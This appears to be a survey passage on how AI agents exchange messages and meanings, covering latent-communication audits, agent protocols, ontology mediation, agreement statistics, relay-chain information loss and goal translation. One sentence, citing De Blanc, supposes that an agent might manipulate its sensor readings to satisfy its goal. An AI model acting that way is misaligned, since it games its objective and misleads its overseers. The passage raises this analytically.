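U_real − U₀ = (U_other − U₀) + (U_real − U_other)

The first part is the effect of receiving any message, even one about the wrong question. Such a message can help by giving the receiver more to compute with, or harm by distracting it. The second part is the effect of the message having the right content. A further comparison, U_real − U_self, measures what a separate sender adds.

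Zhang and Emu applied the audit to LatentMAS with two sizes of Qwen3. The sender and receiver were always copies of the same model. The table gives the effects in percentage points, including those on ARC-Challenge (school science) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

| Model and test | Questions | Total effect | Wrong message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
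| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the harm from receiving any message (−6.17) and the benefit of the right content (+5.17) nearly cancelled, leaving a net effect of only −1.00. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero.

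On 60 MATH-500 questions, the real message raised accuracy by 15.00 percentage points, a net gain of nine correct answers. Messages about other questions raised it by 8.33 points on average, or five answers, so only the remaining 6.67 points, or four answers, depended on the right content. The interval for that part is wide, from 0.42 to 12.50 points. For the larger model, the interval for the right content includes zero, and none of the ARC-Challenge effects differs clearly from zero either.

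A receiver can sometimes supply the right content itself, without a second agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be chance. On MATH-500, however, Qwen3-8B scored 10 points higher with the sender's message (four questions out of 40), with an interval from 2.5 to 20 points.

### When the receiver needs the message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a larger audit in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* and found that sending the right content made little difference on standard tests. They also used LatentMAS with copies of one model, but ran 500 questions five times in each setting. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, scores with the right cache and a wrong one differed by at most 2.8 points for all three sizes of Qwen3. This makes Zhang and Emu's estimate of 5.17 points look high, although the two audits did not use identical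 problems and settings.

The result was very different when the receiver needed the message. Cheng and colleagues invented lists that paired four meaningless names with four meaningless words. Only the sender saw the list, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the correct cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list that did not contain the answer, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, which is about chance. With a cache from another question, it was right only about 11% of the time, because it usually gave the answer that fitted the other list.

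If the right message works no better than a wrong one, the channel may be broken, or the receiver may already have the information it needs. A test using facts that only the sender has can distinguish these two cases.

The choice of control also matters. On medical exam questions, replacing the whole cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points. Using a cache from another question instead lowered the score by only 0.4 points (90% interval −1.3 to 2.1). Someone who had tried only the zeros would have concluded that the receiver was using the sender's medical reasoning.

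Cheng and colleagues also ran the private-fact test on C2C's published projector, which connects two different models, and detected no transfer of the sender's facts.

### Swapping messages between different models

C2C can nevertheless improve a receiver's accuracy considerably. To find out why, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, sent caches from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B. C2C raised accuracy on three multiple-choice tests by 12 to 15 points, but a message about the wrong question helped as much, to within half a point. The projector had apparently learned to help the receiver with multiple-choice questions in general. The researchers also trained new C2C projectors, and in 13 of 20 tests the interval for the effect of the right content included zero. In the other seven, the effect was within a few points of zero.

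A projector like this gains little from a better sender. Among the C2C senders tested, the best was 29.85 points more accurate than the worst when working alone, but the combined system improved by only 3.54 points.

Wu and colleagues' own method, Draft-KV, makes the message harder to ignore. The sender drafts an answer and sends the keys and values from the draft, while both models stay frozen. The connection between them is first trained to reproduce a text that the receiver cannot see, so the message has to carry the text's content. Later training adds a penalty if the receiver does much worse with a wrong message than with none. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, was 37.45% with no message, 36.40% with a wrong one and 78.04% with the right one.

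In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on diffusion language models, which start with masked text and revise it repeatedly. Two agents each had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question from the QASC dataset. Both ran on the same frozen model, Dream-7B, with a trained adapter between them. On 1,000 questions, the receiver scored 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the matched message and 46.8% with a wrong one.

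Zhang and Emu's arithmetic makes these results comparable. All effects are in percentage points.

| Method and test | Same weights? | Total effect | Wrong message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2C, MMLU-Redux | No | +12.29 | +12.76 | −0.47 |
| C2C, ARC-Challenge | No | +15.44 | +15.02 | +0.42 |
| Draft-KV, MMLU-Redux | No | +40.59 | −1.05 | +41.64 |
| Diffusion agents, QASC | Yes | +8.2 | −25.8 | +34.0 |

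In the last row, the 34-point effect of the right content has a 95% interval from 30.7 to 37.2, so the receiver clearly used the messages. But communication added only 8.2 points, with an interval from 5.7 to 10.7. Most of the 34-point effect comes from wrong messages hurting performance. A receiver that relies this heavily on its messages is also vulnerable to misrouted ones.

In both Draft-KV and the diffusion experiment, the receiver may have used little more than the sender's answer. Draft-KV's sender writes out its chosen option, and Gazzaev and colleagues trained their QASC messages to preserve the answer label. A receiver that copies the answer is using the message, but this doesn't show that it can use the concepts behind the answer.

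### Gains that need no content

Some developers argue that messages help because a receiver answers different questions correctly with and without them. They calculate the score of an oracle that picks the correct answer whenever at least one run produced it. This overstates the value of messages, because even a meaningless change to the prompt can raise the oracle's score. Suppose a receiver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and such a change corrects five answers and spoils five others. The receiver's accuracy is still 60%, but the oracle scores 65%.

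In November 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues measured this effect in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* with three pairs of different Qwen models. The real oracle chose between the receiver alone, the receiver with a text message and the receiver with a C2C message. For the control, they rotated the order of the answer options or supplied a message written for another question, and matched the number of changed answers to the number in the real comparison. Although these changes contained no information about the answer, they reproduced a median of 76% of the oracle's gain over the receiver alone (interval 68% to 89%).

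The 76% refers to the oracle's gain, not the improvement from sending messages. Text messages improved accuracy in these tests, but C2C often reduced it. On 742 questions from OpenBookQA, a science test, the largest receiver got 617 right alone, 645 with text messages and 598 with C2C. The oracle's gain would still include every answer that C2C corrected.

### Changing one concept at a time

To test the translation of a particular concept, we need a swap that changes that concept. If we replace the message about claim 17 with one about another claim suspected of fraud, the payment agent should withhold payment in both cases, so the audit would show no effect from the swap even if the translation were perfect. A better test is to prepare two versions of claim 17 that differ only in the evidence of fraud, and send the message from each.

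Gazzaev and colleagues used this kind of test on a smaller diffusion model, again with the same weights on both sides. They changed one of the sender's facts and left everything the receiver could see unchanged. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9%. We should record both figures because in about one case in six, the receiver reacted to the new fact but did not reach the right answer.

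A receiver can react to every message and still get the meaning backwards, as with the earlier swap of "approve" and "reject". It would score perfectly on a test of whether it responds to messages. But it would make fewer correct payments with the real messages than with messages about randomly chosen claims, so the effect of the right content would be negative.

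## Settling the meaning of terms during an exchange

Agents often meet without a prepared mapping between their concepts. Different models need a trained adapter to exchange latent messages, so these agents have only a common language or message format. Suppose a company's support agent, A, passes tickets to a supplier's agent, B, and marks some of them "urgent". B can ask what the word means if it doesn't know it, but if B already has its own meaning for the word, it has no reason to ask, and A's meaning is silently lost. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) argues that such misunderstandings become more likely and harder to notice when people communicate through AI agents.

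### What agent protocols standardise

An agent protocol sets rules for how agents connect and format messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another.

An MCP server publishes a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for each tool. It can also publish an output schema, which its results must match. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool that returns a field called "temperature". The schema requires a number, but the unit, Celsius, appears only in the description, so a server that returned 72.5 in Fahrenheit would pass validation.

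A2A assumes that agents cannot see each other's models, memory or plans. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) writes that the protocol standardises tasks, messages, the artifacts that tasks produce, and the card that describes each agent. Other agents read the skills listed on this card when they decide where to send work. Ghumare compares the examples given for each skill to product copy, so two agents could both advertise "fraud review" but do quite different work.

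*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the specifications of 18 protocols. Most had good support for delivering messages and defining their structure. Far fewer helped agents clarify a request, maintain shared context or verify that they had understood each other. Only Agora and PXP explicitly supported all three. A2A supported clarification and shared context and partly supported verification, while MCP had little or no support for any of the three.

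Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the request "Book a flight to Springfield". Under A2A, the receiving agent can mark the task as needing input and ask which Springfield the sender means. The July 2026 version of MCP also lets a server pause a call and request missing information, so the low score for clarification seems slightly harsh. But both mechanisms work only if the receiver notices that something is missing. An agent whose database contains only one Springfield will book the flight without asking. Reid and colleagues give the example of "set the counter", where the receiver may choose the wrong counter or the wrong value. They also warn that language models may invent missing details.

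### An early mediator

In the late 1990s, Campbell and Shapiro, in *Algorithms for Ontological Mediation*, described a third agent that finds translations by questioning the other two. When the speaker uses a word that the listener does not know, the mediator takes these steps:

1. Ask the speaker for a broader class that contains the concept. If the listener does not know that word either, find a translation for it first, in the same way.
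2. Ask the listener for the narrower classes it has under that broader class.
3. Discard any whose names the speaker also knows. The rest are candidates.

Suppose a British agent says "lift" to an American one, and a mediator searches for the equivalent American term. The British agent gives "lifting device" as the broader class, and the American agent lists "crane", "jack" and "elevator" under it. The British agent already has the terms "crane" and "jack", so "elevator" is the remaining candidate. The mediator can repeat the search with other relations, such as parts and wholes, and choose the candidate that appears most often.

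The third step relies on a rule that any word both agents know means the same to both. This rule makes the search possible, but it prevents the mediator from finding false friends. For example, to table a motion in Britain is to put it forward for discussion, while in the United States it usually means to postpone it. A British and an American agent would both know the word, so neither would call the mediator. Campbell and Shapiro acknowledge that shared words can mislead, but leave detecting such misunderstandings to other research.

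The mediator was tested on 57 British and American word pairs, such as "holiday" and "vacation". With the best settings, it found the right American word for 40 of the British ones and gave a wrong word for 7. In the other direction, it got 42 right and 4 wrong. This was an easy test because both agents used WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and their lack of the other dialect's words was only simulated. The mediator would have less shared structure to use if the agents' ontologies were organized differently.

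Agents can often communicate without agreeing on every case. *Ontological Mediation* (Campbell, Chalupsky and Shapiro, 1995) discusses a theory by Lehmann and Cohn that describes each concept as an egg whose yolk is a set of core examples. Two agents need to agree on the yolk but may be able to tolerate differences in the white. They have to compare their verdicts on actual cases to find out where they differ.

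### Testing a word on shared cases

A and B could start by asking each other what "urgent" means. A might define it as "needs an answer today" and B as "stops the customer from working". Definitions help, but the agents may also use the words in them differently. Examples and counterexamples are more specific, especially near the boundary. A might offer one ticket that it only just considers urgent and another that it considers not quite urgent.

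The agents can then label the same 100 tickets without seeing each other's answers. Suppose A calls 30 tickets urgent, B calls 20 urgent, and 15 are in both groups.

| | B: urgent | B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A: not urgent | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 tickets, or 80%. But most tickets are not urgent to either agent, so they would agree often even if they labelled at random. If A called 30% urgent at random and B called 20% urgent at random, their expected agreement would be

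0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the agents achieve. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

In the first row, 15 of the 30 tickets that A calls urgent are not urgent to B, so B may leave them waiting. Messages in the other direction are more reliable, since only 5 of B's 20 urgent tickets are not urgent to A. Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows this difference. With only 30 tickets in A's group, the true share that B would not call urgent could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

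Raw agreement is even more misleading when a term rarely applies. If A suspects fraud in three of 100 tickets and B suspects it in two others, they agree on 95% of the tickets without ever suspecting the same one. For a term like this, the agents should include many cases in the test where it might apply.

The agents can use the 20 disagreements to test proposed translations. Suppose A proposes that the two meanings of "urgent" are equal. B can reject this by citing any of the 15 tickets that only A calls urgent. If 12 of those come from customers whose contracts promise a same-day reply, the agents might instead agree that A's "urgent" corresponds to "urgent or under a same-day contract" in B's terms. This rule would cover 27 of A's 30 urgent tickets, but it would also wrongly include the five that only B calls urgent and any routine ticket under such a contract. The agents need to test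 the rule on new tickets because they devised it to fit the old ones.

An agent may object to a correspondence for other reasons, for example because it would add subclass claims to the agent's own ontology. The best agreement can depend on the task. *Reviving our data foundations is the most disruptive step to data maturity* (Carapella and Jiménez-Ruiz, 2026) suggests that agents for different departments could negotiate the correspondences that most benefit a joint task. The agents should therefore record the purpose of the agreement along with the definition, the test cases and the results.

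The Agora protocol provides a way to store such a record. Yuan and colleagues explain that agents first negotiate in ordinary language, then write the agreed meanings and formats into a "protocol document". Later messages refer to the document by a hash, a code computed from its text, so both agents can check that they are using the same version. For frequent requests, a language model writes a program once to handle later messages. The agents can return to ordinary language if a message does not fit the document, but a message that uses "urgent" in the wrong sense will still fit.

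### Do different models use words alike?

Experiments suggest that models agree more closely on the meaning of some words than others. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate 11 expressions of probability from 0 to 100. The models gave almost identical numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which they rated about 51 on average, compared with 37 in studies of people.

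When Petridis and colleagues also asked for an explanation, most models became more consistent with themselves, but the differences between models grew. Asking another agent what it means by a word may therefore produce a stable answer without bringing the two agents closer to agreement. The models did not see each other's explanations, so the experiment does not show what happens when agents discuss a definition.

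Word choice can matter a great deal when an agent turns a word into an action. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how a language model converts words for the size of a change into numbers in a simulated business setting. The median loss was about $424,000 for "moderately" and $675,000 for "drastically". But the ten words tested produced only a few different median responses, so a receiver may treat two words the same even when the sender meant different things by them.

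More encouragingly, *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that eight models described situations involving different emotions more similarly than randomly chosen groups of people did. The models agreed most on emotions such as pride and happiness, and less on disgust and fear.

The form of the question also affects agreement. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared the verdicts of OLMo 2 32B with those of 11 other models on replies to hateful posts. When the models scored each reply separately, the average kappa was 0.118, partly because many of them gave every reply the same score. When they chose the more coherent of two replies to the same post, OLMo's kappa with Llama 3.3 70B was 0.764. Agents that disagree about whether a ticket is urgent might still agree on which of two tickets is more urgent.

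OLMo's kappa with human experts in that comparison was only 0.214. Two agents can agree on a meaning that the people they work for don't share. If A and B handle tickets for customers, they also need some cases that people have labelled.

### Do agents notice a misunderstanding?

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents puzzles that neither agent could solve alone. In one, the first agent saw four abstract shapes in order and had to describe them so that the second could pick them out of a set of eight. The pairs succeeded in 34 of 100 attempts. People succeed 78% to 96% of the time in similar tasks, though the formats differ too much for an exact comparison.

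Some of these failures came from misreading the pictures, and others from agents not checking that they meant the same thing. Hernandez and Wilson found that GPT-4o agents tended to go along with their partners too readily and to repeat approaches that had already failed. Adding instructions aimed at the common failures raised success across four kinds of puzzle from 60.5% to 70.5%. Both agents were copies of GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the rates could be quite different for newer models or pairs of different models.

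Agents can also lose a meaning that they had apparently settled. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents had to divide shared resources between their projects. Single agents could find the best division, but pairs consistently missed it. One cause was that an expression came to refer to something else as the conversation went on. Poor individual reasoning and a lack of information did not fully explain why pairs did worse.

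Further discussion does not reliably expose such errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 agent debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. A wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Agents agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. These errors became more common in the second round, after the agents had seen each other's answers.

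Pitre and colleagues studied many kinds of mistakes, not just differences in word meaning. Still, their results are a good reason for A and B to label the shared tickets separately. If B sees A's labels first, it may copy them, and the resulting agreement will be little evidence of how B uses "urgent" when working alone. They also found that teams of different models had more communication failures, while teams using a single model had more trouble recovering from errors, perhaps because they shared blind spots.

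### A proposal for network management

Janz, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems*, set out a complete procedure for two agents whose systems use different data models. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not a standard. The procedure has four stages:

1. Each agent makes explicit the ontology implied by its own data model.
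2. The agents discuss their differences, using descriptions, examples, counterexamples and reference vocabularies. They can also ask a human expert. They then propose correspondences, check them on representative cases and record their decisions.
3. They generate a translator that runs as ordinary code, so later messages do not need a language model.
4. They test the translator, and return to the discussion if it fails then or later.

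Janz and colleagues distinguish differences in names, structure and content. A difference in names needs only a dictionary entry. A structural difference needs a rule for converting one form to the other. For example, one standard for optical networks describes all the layers in a single network map, while another has a separate map for each layer and links between them.

The hardest differences are in content, when one agent has a concept that the other lacks. The receiver can refuse the concept, apply a fixed policy or ask a person, but Janz and colleagues prefer that it add the concept to its own ontology and record the change. They also require agents to report a difference they cannot resolve rather than invent a correspondence.

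Adding a concept from a description is risky because the description may be misleading or malicious. Janz and colleagues therefore require authorisation for every such addition. They also recommend recording each description's source so that operators can later undo a change if the source proves untrustworthy.

The default test in the fourth stage is a round trip in both directions, which should return every original record. As we have seen, this test would pass a translator that swaps "approve" and "reject". It could also fail a translator that follows Janz and colleagues' advice to send only the distinctions the exchange needs. The representative cases in the second stage are a better safeguard, provided that both agents judge them independently.

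Janz and colleagues' example of a new measuring instrument joining a network has another weak point. The management agent asks questions only if the instrument provides an unfamiliar kind of data, so if the agent mistakes the data for a kind it already knows, it registers the instrument without asking anything. Campbell and Shapiro's rule about shared words has the same problem. Janz and colleagues present their three examples as sketches and report no experiments, so we do not yet know how often the procedure would work.

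### A fixed vocabulary or negotiation?

The alternative is to give every agent the same vocabulary in advance. The agents then don't have to negotiate meanings, and a program can reject any term not on the list. But Campbell and colleagues' objections from 1995 still apply. A standard leaves out systems built before it existed, and it can limit every agent to what they all have in common. Earlier agent languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL had carefully defined meanings, but Yuan and colleagues note that they relied on hand-built ontologies and were often too rigid for open-ended use. Carapella and Jiménez-Ruiz add that departments in a company sometimes have good reasons for using different terms, and recommend mapping between the departments' glossaries instead of imposing one vocabulary.

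Agents that share a vocabulary can also apply it differently. A and B could both be limited to the labels "urgent" and "not urgent" and still disagree on 20 of 100 tickets. Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, gave three different models the same fixed fields and values for describing software flaws. In one case, two models reported that attacks using a flaw were "confirmed", while the third answered "unknown". A majority vote produced "confirmed", which led to an order to fix the flaw immediately. But the evidence conflicted, and the right response was to hold off.

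Shan and colleagues record "conflicting" whenever the models differ. A program then tries every possible value of the disputed field and acts only if they all lead to the same action. In tests, this method never acted in the 12 cases where it should have held off, and it acted in 17 of the 24 where it should have acted. Majority voting acted wrongly in one of the 12 and acted in 20 of the 24. The methods differ by only one mistaken action, so the evidence is weak, but the principle is also useful for A and B. If B would handle a ticket the same way whether or not it was urgent, they do not need to agree on what "urgent" means for that ticket.

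The two approaches can also work together. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes a standard protocol layer for negotiating meaning. In its tests, agents resolved ambiguous requests more accurately when they used a schema than when they negotiated without one, and the method added no overhead when a request was clear. A and B could sensibly fix the few terms that trigger payments or other costly actions, and negotiate the rest as they come up. They should test both kinds of terms on shared cases, because an agent can misapply a standard term as easily as a negotiated one.

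## Keeping translations valid across many agents and over time

If ten agents all translate directly for one another, they need 10 × 9 = 90 one-way mappings. With a shared hub, they need only ten two-way links, one per agent. Adding an eleventh agent would take 20 more mappings without the hub, but only one more link with it. The Universal Activation Bus connects neural networks through a hub, and the building-data study joined three standards through one combined schema.

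A hub can pass on only the distinctions it contains. Suppose insurers A and B both separate "approved in full" from "approved with conditions", while the hub has only "approved". Both links to the hub are correct, since every claim in either category is approved. Yet a conditional approval from A reaches B as a plain approval, and B may pay it without checking the conditions. A direct mapping from A to B would have kept the distinction. Testing each link separately doesn't reveal the loss, so a test has to send both kinds of approval from A through the hub to B.

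A hub could instead contain every distinction that any agent draws. Pérez and Spivak (2015), in *Toward formalizing ologs*, argue against such a union because every participant would have to read and endorse all of it, which reduces privacy and makes sharing less likely. They prefer a smaller common olog for each pair or group, much as Spivak and Kent suggested for two people. A and B could then keep "approved with conditions" between themselves. But ten agents form 45 pairs, so building an olog for every pair brings back much of the work that a hub avoids. A sensible compromise is to use a hub for ordinary communication and direct mappings for the few pairs that need finer distinctions.

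### Joining two mappings into one

A hub links A to B by combining a mapping from A to the hub with one from the hub to B. If both mappings are functors between schemas, the combined mapping is a functor too. Using Δ to bring data back from B to A gives the same result whether it goes directly or through the hub. The same is true of Σ, except that row identifiers may differ.

Spivak and Wisnesky prove a similar result for queries that apply Δ, then Π, then Σ. A single query of this form can replace any two run in sequence if three conditions hold. The schemas must have finitely many distinct paths, the mapping for Π must match attributes one-to-one, and the tables that Σ combines must have the same columns as the table they go into. Without the last condition, the combined query might not have this form.

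The rules used in relational data exchange are harder to combine. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues give an example with students and courses in *Composing Schema Mappings*. The first mapping copies a table of who takes which course and gives every student an ID number. The second produces a table of IDs and courses. If Ana takes logic and algebra, the two mappings together list both courses under a single ID.

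The obvious shortcut is a rule that if someone takes a course, some ID is enrolled in it. But this lets the ID vary from course to course, so Ana could become student 75 in logic and student 84 in algebra. The correct rule has to say that one function g assigns an ID to each name n:

∃g ∀n ∀c (Takes(n, c) → Enrollment(g(n), c))

This is a second-order rule because it asserts that a function exists, while the original rules assert only that individual values exist. *Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings* (Arenas, Pérez and colleagues, 2009) explains that rules of this kind can express any finite chain of such mappings. First-order logic is enough for Ana's case but not for every case, and the combined rules can be exponentially longer than the originals. *Composition with Target Constraints* (Arenas, Fagin and Nash) shows that even second-order rules are sometimes not enough if the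 target databases have their own constraints. Running two mappings one after the other may therefore be safer than writing a direct mapping by hand.

Alignments that each pass the logical tests can also fail when combined. Suppose A has a class for claims on stolen cars that are found burnt out, and places it under both "theft claim" and "fire claim". The hub has both broader classes and allows them to overlap, so A's alignment with the hub is coherent. B declares the two classes disjoint. B's alignment with the hub is coherent too, because the hub has no class that falls under both. But when we merge all three ontologies, A's class for burnt-out stolen cars can no longer have any members. Rovai therefore combined the bridges between IES, HQDM and BFO and tested them again, and they passed.

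### How much survives a chain of relays

Messages often pass through several agents. If each relay keeps 95% of the distinctions it receives, and the losses are independent, then 0.95ⁿ of the original distinctions remain after n relays, which is 77% after five and 60% after ten.

The total loss depends heavily on whether the relays lose the same distinctions. If all ten relays lack the same 5% of the original distinctions, the first one removes them and 95% survive the whole chain, but only 50% survive if each relay lacks a different 5%. Real losses follow patterns. For example, *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) points out that when software trims text to fit a model's limits, what disappears depends on the trimming rule and the layout of the data.

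In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured the losses with briefs that each contained 12 invented facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due. A language model rewrote the brief in a set format, a second copy rewrote that message without seeing the original, and so on for six relays. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format, compared with the 74% that would have survived if each relay had independently kept 95%. In most formats, nearly all the loss came when the first copy put the brief into the required format.

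Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, lost far more:

| Format | Facts left after one relay | After six relays |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact | 96% | 82% |
| JSON with fixed fields | 80% | 75% |
| Subject, relation and object on each line | 82% | 61% |
| A label and a value on each line | 77% | 62% |

JSON lost 20 points at the first relay but only about 5 in total over the next five relays, so a single loss rate per relay would describe it badly.

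Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third relay. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the small model's chains, depending on the format, and correct names survived about as often. A mistranslated term would probably persist just as reliably. But these relays were all copies of one model, told to repeat everything, so the experiment doesn't measure translation between different concepts.

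Translation between human languages is a closer comparison. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back, for 100 rounds. Llama-3.1-8B lost facts slowly through French and much faster through Thai. One original news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load fell onto a car. The versions translated through Thai were still readable news stories, but after ten rounds a bus had received the fine, and after 100 rounds a small car had received compensation.

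Some chains mixed models and used two to four intermediate languages. After ten rounds, the original supported only 5% to 8% of the statements in the final text. Ten rounds meant 30 to 50 translations, and the 95% rule would leave 21% after 30 and 8% after 50. The comparison is rough because the score counts statements in the output, not facts kept from the source. The models were small and are now old, so current ones should do better. Even with Llama, removing almost all randomness from its output limited the damage from translating through French to a slight drop in the first two rounds.

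*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that small biases in each rewriting can build up and pull different texts towards similar end states. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tracked individual pieces of information through 100 rounds and found that some categories soon disappeared while others lasted. A chain that keeps 77% of distinctions on average may therefore have lost every distinction of one kind.

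### Going back to the source

Losses can be much larger when agents summarise a message instead of repeating it. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split mathematics and arithmetic problems into stages. On competition mathematics, Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems when each stage received only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when each stage also received the original problem. In a control on arithmetic problems, adding text of similar length without the problem's content recovered none of the lost accuracy.

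Most of the loss came from stages that condensed the problem. In a three-stage version, one stage listed the quantities in the problem, and Gemma scored 36.5 points lower without the original text. When Bu and colleagues told that stage to list the relationships between the quantities too, the gap fell to 7.0 points. A translation can fail in the same way if it keeps every term but drops the rules that connect them.

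It also matters where in the chain an agent sees the source again. In a test of a pipeline with one condensing step, all seven models did better when the stage after that step saw the original than when the stage before it did. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) explains why: more reasoning can improve how an agent uses a report, but cannot recover a fact that the report leaves out.

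A report's contents should depend on what the receiver will do next. In an example from Ao and colleagues, a service centre has 12 appointments but capacity for only 11, so it needs one outside provider. A one-bit report can state whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. If the particular provider is free, the centre can complete its plan at once. The broader question covers more providers, but a "yes" only shows the centre which record to open.

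An agent with access to the source may still trust the message over it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave receivers enough evidence to answer on their own, then added a message from another agent. Up to 32% of their correct answers became wrong, and in 94% of the cases the researchers audited, the receiver had adopted the sender's specific mistake.

### Comparing two routes

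If two routes connect the same agents, we can send the same items along both and compare the results. Pérez and Spivak describe such a comparison within a single olog. One path goes from a person to their address and then to the city it is in, while another goes directly from the person to the city they live in, so both should lead to the same city. Other pairs of paths should not agree, such as one that leads to the person's own house number and one that leads to the house number of the richest household in their city. Someone who understands the concepts has to decide which routes should match.

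Suppose the mapping from A to B is correct, but the one from C to B swaps "approve" and "reject". When A approves a claim, B receives "approve" directly but "reject" through C. Comparing the two routes reveals an error, but not which mapping caused it. Ten fully connected agents allow 720 such comparisons, because each of the 90 ordered pairs has eight possible intermediaries. A program can run them all without any labelled cases. It will also report some harmless differences, such as when C lacks a distinction that the direct route keeps.

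Suppose that all nine mappings into B swap the two words and all nine mappings out of B swap them back, perhaps because their developers relied on the same faulty glossary. Every approval reaches B as a rejection, whichever route it takes, but messages that pass through B to another agent come out right. All 720 comparisons succeed, and so does every round trip. The test also misses any distinction that both routes lose. In a pure hub network, each pair of agents has only one route, so there is nothing to compare, which is another reason to keep a few direct mappings.

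### When an agent changes

A mapping can become wrong without anyone editing it. If insurer A changes its "premium" column from monthly to yearly amounts, the column still holds numbers and the mapping to B still runs, but B now receives premiums 12 times too high. Similarly, a linear map fitted to a neural network's activations will still run after the network is retrained, but its output may be wrong.

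Developers can sometimes update a mapping automatically after a schema revision. If they describe the revision as a mapping from A's old schema to its new one, they can invert that mapping and then apply the existing mapping to B. This works well if the revision loses no information. But if the revision drops the column for the type of claim, it has no exact inverse. Arenas and colleagues discuss weaker inverses for such cases, including one that restores each claim with an unknown type, so B can at least see that the type is missing. The method can correct the premiums only if the description of the revision includes the change from monthly to yearly amounts.

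Test results should list the exact versions they apply to. Rovai identifies the IES file by a content hash, because another line of releases has a different number of classes. A program can compare hashes before it uses an alignment and stop if they differ. The same check works for a model's weights if the developer has the file, but not for an agent that another company hosts, which may change without notice.

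### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

A change of concepts can also leave an agent's goal undefined. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it's no longer obvious which states meet the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis (*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, 2011). A programmer could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because the readings only stand in for what the programmer wants, and the agent might manipulate them.

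His method translates the goal with a probabilistic map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. If U gives the value of each old state t, then the value of a new state s is

(U∘φ)(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t)

A program finds φ by fitting it jointly with a second map from old states to new ones. For each action, the program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates the prediction back. This translated prediction should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold when the program starts from an old state, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The program adjusts both maps to reduce the total Kullback–Leibler divergence.

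Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a valve open. Its old model has two states, "open" with a value of 1 and "closed" with a value of 0. Its new model has the states "high flow" and "low flow", and the fitted φ is as follows.

| New state | Probability of "open" | Probability of "closed" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High flow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low flow | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |

The agent still prefers high flow, as its owner would want. But the 0.3 comes from how well the two models' predictions match, not from what low flow is worth. If the valve supplies a sprinkler system, low flow may be useless.

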